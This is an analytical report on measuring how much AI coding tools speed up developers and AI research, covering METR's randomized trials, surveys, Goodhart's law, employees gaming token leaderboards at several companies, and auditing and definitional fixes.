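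These experiments removed the confounding that affects ordinary usage data, but they still measured output by counting things such as pull requests. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can raise the number of lines, commits or pull requests without more work getting done. If developers with AI split the work of ten pull requests into 12 or 13, a randomized trial will show a gain of about 26%. Randomization can't correct this, because the AI itself causes the distortion.

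### METR's 2025 trial

METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before randomly assigning how developers would do them. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

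METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression of roughly this form:

log(time) = α + β × AI + γ × log(forecast time) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The forecast measures difficulty, which mattered because the 136 tasks with AI were, by chance, slightly harder than the 110 without. Comparing average times gives a 34% slowdown, but the regression gives 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

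The screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its work. They accepted less than 44% of what it generated. METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including unreliable AI output, the size of the projects and the developers' deep knowledge of them. The trial was too small to test these explanations rigorously.

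Relative to the forecast length of the task, developers wrote 47% more code when they could use AI, but they also took 19% longer. They therefore produced about 24% more lines per hour (1.47 / 1.19), so a dashboard that tracked this rate would have shown a productivity gain even though the same tasks were taking longer. Some of the extra lines may have been worthwhile, such as additional tests, in which case the extra time produced something useful.

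### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand, the developers believed they needed 80 minutes with AI but actually needed 119. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (about 0.6, with or without AI), but they misjudged how AI changed those times. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

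Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work does not fully address why they got this wrong. One participant found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, though not faster, and work that feels easier may also seem quicker.

There is more than one way to use this gap to correct other self-reports, and the results differ. Suppose someone reports a fourfold speedup, which means saving 75% of the time. The developers in the trial overestimated their savings by 39 percentage points, and subtracting those leaves a saving of 36%, or a speedup of about 1.6. But they also underestimated their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80), and dividing the fourfold speedup by that factor leaves about 2.7. We can't tell from the trial which correction is better, or whether either applies to newer tools. The trial does show that skilled people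 can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

### What the trial could not show

METR warned against generalizing from the slowdown. The developers in its trial knew their code unusually well, and AI might help much more in small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR also expected that more reliable AI would speed up even these developers.

One of the 16 participants found the result plausible but objected to broad readings of it. This developer had kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended projects were also hard to define as separate tasks in advance, so they tended to stay out of the trial even if AI would have helped more with them. The models had also improved so much in the few months since the trial that the developer found it much harder to believe they were still a hindrance.

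The first two objections suggest that the trial underestimated AI's benefit across all of a developer's work. The limit of two hours per task would also lead to an underestimate if AI saves more time on longer tasks. None of this undermines the estimate for the tasks that developers submitted. The participant's sense of having become faster since the trial is weaker evidence, because such impressions were so wrong during the trial.

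A different trial might also have produced a very different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data, assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as treatment effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, 95% of repeated trials would find a change in time between −55% and +193%, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. METR's interval is much narrower because it covers only the uncertainty about these developers and their projects, not about developers in general. The wider range depends on the assumption that effects vary as much in coding as in medicine and economics, and it is not known whether they do.

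### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and younger. The design was the same, but METR now paid $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks.

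| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time. An 18% reduction would let a developer do 22% more tasks per hour. But both later intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that some posts nonetheless presented the result as an 18% productivity boost.

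METR called the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect. It thought developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it based this largely on conversations with participants and considered its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

### Which way the faults point

By late 2025, many open-source developers were used to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The table lists these and other problems, with the likely direction of the error each one causes.

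| Problem | Effect on the comparison | Error in the estimated speedup |
|---|---|---|
| People declined to work without AI | The trial lost those who expected to gain most | Too low |
| Participants withheld tasks | The trial lost tasks on which AI would save most | Too low |
| Lower pay | More people and tasks probably stayed out | Probably too low |
| Participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Tasks that were slow by hand may have dropped out | Probably too low |
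| Several agents ran at once | Participants couldn't tell how much time each task took | Either direction |
| The quality of the finished work differed | The two groups of tasks no longer represented the same work | Either direction |

The lower pay also makes it harder to compare the two trials. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people didn't take part, but it lowered the pay at the same time and can't separate the two effects.

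Tasks are hard to time when people do other work while an agent runs. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one task, spends an hour on another, and then spends 20 minutes checking the agent's work. Recording 80 minutes for the first task makes AI look too slow. Recording 20 minutes is about right if the other task went at its usual speed, but too favorable to AI if the developer kept breaking off to answer the agent's questions. In the first trial, most people worked with one AI tool at a time, so the problem mattered less.

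Unfinished tasks cause a different kind of bias from withheld ones. Participants withhold tasks before random assignment, so the comparison stays fair for the tasks that remain. But when a participant gives up on tasks after assignment, only one group loses them, and the groups are no longer alike. One developer, for example, finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably lower bounds on AI's true effect. It thought the bias was limited, because withholding seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks. But the most active AI users were the most likely to be missing, and an AI company's staff are probably more like those users than like the developers who stayed.

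### How much the missing tasks could matter

The effect of AI on all of a developer's work is the average of its effects on submitted and withheld tasks, weighted by how long each group would have taken without AI. The trial estimates only the effect on submitted tasks.

Suppose AI reduces the time for submitted tasks by 4%, as METR estimated for new developers, and the time for withheld tasks by 80%. If the withheld tasks would have taken 10% of the total hours without AI, AI reduces the total by about 12%, a speedup of 1.13. If they would have taken 40%, it reduces the total by about 34%, a speedup of 1.52. The trial result would be 4% in both cases because the trial excludes the withheld tasks.

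Usage logs include the tasks that developers withhold from trials. The logs could show that a task took two hours with AI, but a figure of 20 hours by hand would be the developer's guess. A trial measures the time by hand, but only for tasks that people are willing to do without AI.

The two sources can still complement each other. If trial participants shared all the code they merged during the trial, researchers could calculate how much of it came from submitted tasks. A trial that covered 90% of the work would deserve far more confidence than one that covered 30%.

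Including every withheld task might not give the right answer either. Developers take on some of these tasks only because AI makes them quick, so the hours saved on them overstate the gain. METR suggests that the tasks in its trials fall between the mix developers would choose without AI and the mix they choose with it, which makes the results hard to translate into either kind of uplift.

Better AI also makes such trials more expensive, because tasks done without AI take longer relative to tasks done with it. Suppose a trial has 100 tasks that each take one hour with AI, and participants do half of them without AI. If AI makes people twice as fast, the trial needs 150 hours of work. If it makes them ten times as fast, the trial needs 550 hours, which would cost $82,500 at METR's original rate. Researchers can reduce some of this cost by using fewer tasks, since a larger effect is easier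 to detect.

### What technical workers reported in 2026

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to give up AI. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

The survey's figure for March 2025 falls within the period of METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But the trial's result makes it hard to take a remembered gain of 1.3 at face value.

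Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedup, or may have overcorrected for it.

METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. It was somewhat suspicious of two more, because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, and METR had too little information about the other two.

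Published surveys generally report larger gains than experiments do. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration, because most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, while most of the experiments tested the weaker tools of 2024 or earlier. METR knows of only one study that measured perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same outcome, its own early 2025 trial.

METR still recommends that AI companies run such surveys. It suggests that they ask about value instead of speed, ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff, define the question carefully, and survey enough people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering.

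### Trials in which everyone has AI

METR (2026) listed several ways to fix its trials. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay participants more, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. It could also randomly assign people, rather than individual tasks, to the AI and no-AI conditions. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might decline to take part, and the results would be less precise.

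Another option is to give everyone the same task. Participants then have no tasks to withhold, and researchers can compare two AI models instead of AI with no AI, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data).

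People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8. Counting only active human time also deals with part of the timing problem, because it excludes time when the AI works alone.

The speedup is relative to Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast on this task as they would be by hand, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot did not measure how much Opus 4.6 helped. The result also covers only one task, and AI models tend to do well on tasks like it that have a clear numerical goal. A large gain in time can also correspond to a small gain in results. If most of the improvement to the script comes in the first few hours, someone who reaches the eight-hour level early may have a script that is only slightly faster at the end.

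More tasks would make such a test more representative. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on a set of perhaps 50 tasks whenever a new model comes out. It estimates that hour-long tasks would cost about $10,000 per model, and potentially ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Each task would need different engineers every time, since anyone who had seen it before would be faster.

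The proposal favors tasks that are easy to check, but automatic checks can make AI look better than it is. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests. A trial that stopped timing when the tests passed would leave out the time needed to make such code acceptable.

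### Randomizing access and reading the logs

A company can also combine the strengths of trials and logs by randomly assigning which AI each employee gets and measuring the results in its ordinary records. The experiments that Cui and colleagues analysed already worked this way. Because employees do their normal work, the company doesn't have to ask them to submit tasks, and the records include work they would have kept out of a trial.

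*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience running studies of AI uplift, nearly all of them randomized trials. The interviewees said that it was hard to keep control groups from using AI, and that AI systems changed during a study. Their suggestions included phased rollouts and fixed model versions. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study offers limited evidence of how well these suggestions would work inside one.

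A company could give a new model to randomly chosen teams first. Like any staggered rollout, this would measure only what the new model adds to the previous one. The company would need to correct for incomplete uptake, as in the Copilot experiments, and for people on other teams getting the model early. Suppose 80% of people on the early teams use the new model, 10% of people on the other teams get it through colleagues, and the early teams produce 14% more than the others. The effect on people who use the model because their team got it early is then 14 / (0.8 − 0.1), or 20%. A head start of a few weeks would miss gains that come later, after people have learned to use the model well.

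The company could keep the coding tool the same and randomly assign each engineer one of two models each week, without telling them which. This also estimates the gain from one model to the next, but engineers' expectations would influence the result less. Engineers might still recognise the weaker model and save hard tasks for the following week, which would exaggerate the difference between the models. Assigning each model for longer periods would reduce this problem.

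A company could multiply such estimates across successive models. If three releases in a row each made people 1.3 times as productive as the one before, the total gain would be a factor of about 2.2. But someone would still have to measure the gain from no AI to the first model. The mix of work also changes, because each comparison covers the tasks people choose at the time, and later ones may include many that nobody would have done by hand.

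An experiment could also randomly assign each team a computing budget for its agents. This would estimate the value of additional use, which a company needs to know when setting budgets. It would reveal little about the total effect of AI, because even the teams with the smallest budgets would use AI for the tasks where it helps most.

Only taking AI away from people estimates the full effect of having it. METR's survey asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR found these answers hard to interpret and suggests that a future survey could remove some respondents' access for a month, with a known probability. If those respondents were chosen at random, their employer could also compare their output with that of colleagues who kept access. This comparison would somewhat overstate what AI adds, because it would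 include the time people need to get used to working by hand again.

Taking AI away from researchers would reduce a company's output only slightly if it affected a few people at a time. If one researcher in 50 worked without AI each month, and AI doubles what a researcher gets done, the company would lose about 1% of its research output. With 500 researchers, it would collect 120 researcher-months of work without AI over a year. That may be enough to detect a twofold gain, but the estimate would average over every model the company used that year.

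All four designs share the weakness of the Copilot experiments if they measure output by counting lines or pull requests. A company could instead have experienced staff rate a random sample of the finished work without knowing which model its authors had used. This would be slower than reading a dashboard, but it would keep longer code or smaller pull requests from being counted as a gain.

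## What happens when the measure becomes a target

Counts of code and AI use become less reliable when a company judges people by them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a goal.

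### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can become less reliable when it is used as a target. In each, someone has a goal, such as valuable work, but acts on a proxy that is easier to measure, such as code share, merged lines or tokens. Raising the proxy then weakens its relationship with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a company ranks its teams by merged lines, and half of the variance in lines reflects the value of the work while the other half comes from unrelated factors such as wordy code. If both halves follow a bell curve, then:

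expected lead in value = lead in lines × (variance due to value ÷ total variance)

A team 40% above average in lines would be only about 20% above average in value, even if nobody cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to correct for, because an analyst can adjust for the noise in a measure if they know how large it is. The effect also applies when a company tracks lines, commits and tokens and publishes whichever grew fastest, since that figure will tend to be the one that most overstates its progress.

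In extremal Goodhart, the proxy moves outside the range where it tracked the goal. As a team's code share rises from 10% to 50%, AI mostly replaces typing that took people substantial time. To get from 95% to 100%, engineers have to ask an agent for one-word corrections that they could make faster themselves, so the share rises while the time saved falls.

Causal Goodhart happens when a manager acts on the proxy directly. Teams with new codebases and good automatic tests may have both a high code share and large time savings. If a manager sees this and orders every team to reach a 75% code share, the other teams can comply without getting the new codebases and tests that made AI useful.

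In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own goals respond to the measure. For example, if a company counts tokens, an engineer who wants a good review may have an agent do pointless work.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Token counts look prone to such errors, since a single runaway agent can use far more tokens than a productive colleague.

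### Targets at Meta and Google

Meta set targets for its engineers' use of AI. For the last quarter of 2025, it wanted 55% of code changes in some groups to be agent-assisted, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of engineers in some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. People Matters, citing documents that Business Insider reviewed, says the second target was for the organisation responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger.

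Meta could meet the second target with an AI code share of only about 49%. This would happen if 65% of engineers wrote just over 75% of their code with AI, the rest didn't use AI, and everyone wrote the same amount of code. The first target doesn't require AI to write most of any change.

It is unclear how strictly Meta enforced these targets. One division aimed for 50–80% AI-assisted code, but a senior manager there wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics", quoted in Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*. Meta does consider AI use in performance reviews, where it can affect promotions and bonuses, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Managers are supposed to assess how effectively people use the tools, which is harder to inflate than a count.

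The evidence about Google's engineers is weaker. A spokesperson at first denied that the company considered AI use in reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. Managers later told some non-technical employees that their AI use would count in reviews, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*. Staff in sales and strategy write little of Google's code, so this pressure can't explain much of the company's 75% code share, though engineers may still conclude that their own AI use will soon count too.

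### Token rankings

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Together they used about 60 trillion in 30 days, and the top user accounted for 281 billion, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees*. The top user's total was about 400 times the average. Gergely's *The Pulse* reports that engineers at Meta said people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Meta took the leaderboard down in April 2026, but said it did so because someone had shared the data outside the company.

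One of the engineers suspected that Meta wanted more AI use because records of real work can help train its next coding model. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Meta, to improve its models, asked engineers to make at least one code change a week with its in-house coding agent. Such requests may be sensible, but they raise the count of AI-assisted changes whether or not the agent saves anyone time.

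Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that some employees gave agents pointless tasks to climb KiroRank, a ranking the company shut down in May. Several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who did it after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon told Tech Newsday, in *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, that employees had created KiroRank as a beta project and that the company doesn't treat AI usage as a performance metric. But one employee quoted in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon* believed that managers were looking at the numbers anyway.

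A Microsoft engineer gave Gergely the most detailed account. The company's dashboards track both tokens and the percentage of code that AI writes, and the engineer worried about seeming to use AI too little. So the engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build feature prototypes and threw them away, and used the agent even when working by hand would have been much faster. The first two habits inflate only token use, but the third can inflate code share while slowing the engineer down.

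Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend, which at one point was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Engineers could also look up what their colleagues had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if the amount of work they have for the AI stays the same.

These accounts show that gaming happens, but not how common it is. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes the reports of inflated use as anecdotal.

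### A quota of 200 queries

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaming at a medical-device company in China, using logs that let the researchers read every query. The company required about 5,000 employees to each send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeatedly falling short. Of the employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. Of all the queries, 31% were either repeats from the same month or unrelated to work.

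The company later lowered the quota to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare them. The lower quota reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month. About 90% of that reduction was in repeated or off-task queries, and the change in other queries was small and not statistically significant. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

The higher quota therefore seems to have harmed the company's actual goal, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong version of Goodhart's law. The sales data come from only eight branches, so the 7% is less certain than the drop in junk queries. The quota also did some good, as the share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 15% before it to 59% three months later.

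Writing code is different from querying a company database, and software engineers probably have more real uses for AI. But an AI company could look for the same signs of gaming in its own logs. If Meta's engineers cluster just above a 75% code share, for example, some of them are probably aiming for the target.

Tokens are a weak measure of output even without a quota. Agarwal and colleagues spent five weeks following 404 engineers at JetBrains, which had no target for AI use. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th). Ranking engineers by tokens would mainly identify those who habitually work through agents.

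Pressure to produce more code can also have mixed results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold by April 2026, but the share merged fell from 91% to 85%. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code tokens per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. The study attributes most of the gain to developers' accumulated use of AI and little to the mandate, though the mandate may have encouraged that use. Pull request counts alone don't measure how much of the increase was useful.

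### Does it help not to reward lines of code?

Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so its line counts should be less distorted than Amazon's token rankings. This is a good reason to doubt that deliberate padding explains much of the eightfold rise in code per engineer. However, Anthropic's assurance doesn't cover rewards for using Claude.

People also respond to measures when no bonus depends on them. Meta's leaderboard gave its winners titles such as "Token Legend", and Amazon says that token use doesn't count in performance reviews. Both companies let employees see how their colleagues ranked, which gives each person more reason to game the measure than a company-wide average would.

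Culture can affect the figures even without any ranking. An Anthropic employee described "leaning hard into Claudifying" for about a year and said they had not personally written any code for about five months. Someone this committed to using Claude may use it even for edits that would be quicker by hand. This would raise Claude's share of the code but not necessarily the number of lines, so not rewarding line counts does little to prevent it.

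The number of merged lines can rise because AI saves time for the code's author but not for everyone else. Suppose an engineer spends five minutes getting AI to write a small tool that will save 20 minutes, and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing it. The engineer gains 15 minutes and the company loses 15, yet the line count goes up. The engineer isn't trying to inflate the count and may not know how long the review took.

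Some evidence suggests that such burdens are common. In a survey of JetBrains employees, 55% of those who answered the question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a participant described an organisation whose AI-generated code was growing from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The participant had no way of working out what the code was worth.

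Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change, which reduces the work of reviewing code. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but people still have to find many bugs, and faster review also lets more low-value code through.

### Incentives in both directions

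A developer that sells a coding agent benefits from reporting that the agent writes nearly all of its own code. Thubron compares the competing claims to a "bragging-rights fight", and Anthropic's finance chief quoted the figure of over 90% on an investing podcast. Companies that sell computing power or own stakes in AI developers also have this incentive. Roytburg (2026) points out in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they encourage their staff to use.

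In a safety determination, a developer could benefit from a low estimate of its AI usage or share of AI-written code. If a high figure helped to show that AI had greatly accelerated research, the developer might have to add safeguards or delay a release. Laws limiting recursive self-improvement would give it more reason to prefer a low estimate. The risk of understatement is inferred from these incentives, whereas the documented cases of gaming all involve people inflating their use of AI.

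A developer could respond to both incentives without falsifying any records. If its code per engineer had grown eightfold, as Anthropic's has, it could cite that figure in its marketing and a cautious estimate of a 1.6-fold speedup in its safety assessment, and defend both figures.

Anthropic's behavior doesn't clearly fit either incentive. It warned that its eightfold figure overstates productivity, which makes the figure less impressive as advertising but also less alarming. In November it told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress. That goes against the incentive to avoid burdensome obligations, though it may have impressed the investors.

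The table gives the main pressures on each kind of figure.

| Figure | Pressure upward | Pressure downward |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Marketing, targets for AI use, enthusiasm for the company's own product | Possible rules on how much of the work people must do |
| Lines merged per engineer | Marketing, code that is cheap to write | Limited time for review |
| Tokens used | Rankings, minimum spending targets | Budgets and spending caps |
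| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Enthusiasm, leading questions | Knowledge that the answers feed into a safety determination |
| Estimated pace of AI progress | Investors' interest in fast progress | Obligations that follow from crossing a threshold |

Pressure to increase token use can also become pressure to reduce it within months. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending, according to Fortune (2026). A fall in token use after such a cap would be poor evidence that AI had become less useful.

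### Measures that nobody is rewarded for

The simplest remedy is to collect a figure without judging anyone by it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spend for resource accounting at most. The participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* likewise compared code volume to a canary in a coal mine, a warning sign rather than a goal.

Shopify, the e-commerce company, renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering also talks to the biggest spenders about what they are doing, which would make pointless use embarrassing.

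With this remedy, managers lose an easy way to get people to try AI, which was the one clear benefit of the medical-device company's quota. Staff may also suspect that the figure still counts, as they did at Amazon. And the remedy works only on staff, so a company's leaders still have a reason to influence the figure if its sales or safety obligations depend on it.

### Adjusting for quality

A company can try to count only useful code. After closing KiroRank, Amazon began tracking "normalized deployments", which The Decoder describes as AI-generated code that is useful. But someone has to decide what is useful, and automatic rules for this are easy to satisfy. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI-written tests can run a program's code without checking the behavior its developer cared about. A team could raise its test coverage from 60% to 95% this way without catching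 any more bugs.

Using several measures at once makes them harder to game. *EngThrive* (2026) describes a system at Microsoft that tracks speed, ease and quality, and also checks that developers' experience is improving. An engineer who pads code to look faster may then do worse on quality. But the company has to maintain more measures, and it could still publish only the most flattering one.

Expert ratings are harder to game but take time. If two engineers each spend half an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen changes, that is 200 hours of skilled work. Authors who know the criteria can have AI polish their code and descriptions to suit the raters. Raters may also find it hard to tell whether a well-written change was worth making.

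### Counting code that lasts

Another option is to count only lines that are still in the codebase after, say, six months, which excludes code that the team soon deletes or rewrites. For example, a team might have merged 10,000 lines a quarter before it had AI and 50,000 after. If 80% of the earlier lines lasted six months but only 40% of the later ones did, its output of lasting code grew 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

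The main drawback is the delay, since a developer may release several models before the six months are over. Survival is also an imperfect sign of value. Useless code can last for years because nobody dares to remove it, and a team could inflate the measure by postponing its cleanup. Good code may disappear quickly if AI makes it easy to replace with something better. The measure is particularly unsuitable for research, where a script that someone runs once and deletes may produce an important result.

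### Random audits

Auditors could instead check a random sample of logged work. Gong and colleagues' study is a good model. A language model sorted queries by relevance to work, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of three people on 1,000 randomly selected queries. Agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

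A modest sample is enough for an audit. If 31% of 400 randomly chosen agent sessions turn out to be padding, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. At 15 minutes per session, human auditors would need 100 hours. It is harder to recognise padding that looks like work. The Microsoft engineer's discarded prototypes would probably pass as genuine experiments unless the auditor asked what became of them. Outside auditors would also need access to confidential code and conversations.

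Session records also help in checking code share. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined 786 merged pull requests at a financial technology startup. Of these, 229 (29%) carried an explicit sign of an AI agent. Another 428 had no such sign and came from the lead engineer's account. Transcripts were available for 342 of those 428, and they showed that agents had opened 330. Counting all 428 brings the agent-associated total to 84%, though an agent that opens a pull request may not have written all of its code.

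### Fixing definitions in advance

A startup that reported 29% AI-generated code one year and 84% the next could therefore have changed only its definition. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, raises this possibility for Google, whose reported code share tripled in eighteen months. Google did not disclose its method, so the increase could reflect more use of AI, a broader definition of AI-generated code, or both.

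Companies could prevent this by publishing, before they collect the data, which code they will count, how they will attribute it, and how they will treat generated files. This takes little work at first, but the definition will become outdated as tools change. A rule written for autocomplete may make no sense for agents that plan and write whole features. When a company changes its definition, it can publish figures under both versions for a few quarters so readers can see how much of any jump comes from the change.

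Keeping the definition fixed doesn't stop a company from choosing a favorable one at first, and it gives staff a stable target to game. An outside body could write the definition and keep secret which weeks are audited until they are over. Staff would then have to game the measure all year to be sure of affecting the result.

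## From faster staff to faster AI progress

A company could measure its staff's speedup perfectly and still not know how much faster its models are improving. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it converted the fourfold productivity uplift its staff reported into less than a twofold speedup in overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also puts that speedup below twofold, but disputes both the fourfold figure and Anthropic's method of converting it into progress.

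### What staff meant by fourfold

The fourfold figure is a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary mean. For example, answers of 1, 4 and 16 have an ordinary mean of 7 but a geometric mean of 4. This limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but doesn't correct for a general tendency to guess too high.

Anthropic did not at first publish the survey question or the number of respondents. Redwood objected that the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up Anthropic's work, since most outsiders couldn't use the model. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a system card that described the survey. It was the March poll of 130 employees, which was informal, opt-in and run on Slack, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Employees picked from a list of options instead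 of entering a number, and the question included a 1.25-fold uplift as an example.

An opt-in poll probably attracts enthusiasts, which would raise the result, while the low example may have pulled answers down. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such a question won't produce reliable figures, particularly because many employees now do different kinds of work than they did with weaker models.

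The poll also asked only about people's core projects. If those projects took up half of the working week before AI, and AI didn't help with the rest, then by Amdahl's law the overall speedup would be only 1.6 times, even if the fourfold answer were accurate.

### Faster staff, more staff or the same tasks

A fourfold uplift could mean a fourfold serial labor acceleration (faster staff), the quantity that Kwa estimated from code output. Redwood distinguishes this from two other meanings:

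- Parallel labor acceleration: AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, with similar skills and knowledge, who don't use it.
- Current-work acceleration: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Making a team's members faster speeds up a project more than enlarging the team by the same factor, because some steps have to follow one another. Suppose a project takes 40 days, 30 for work that more people could share and 10 for steps that must be done in order. If everyone worked four times as fast, the project would take 10 days. With four times as many people, it would take 17.5 days, a speedup of 2.3 times instead of 4. Current-work acceleration, which is nearly the same as METR's uplift on new tasks, can be higher than either.

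Redwood guessed that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It had low confidence in these figures and published no data to support them. It believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would put the acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood's guess is no better documented than the poll, but it refers to a clearly defined quantity.

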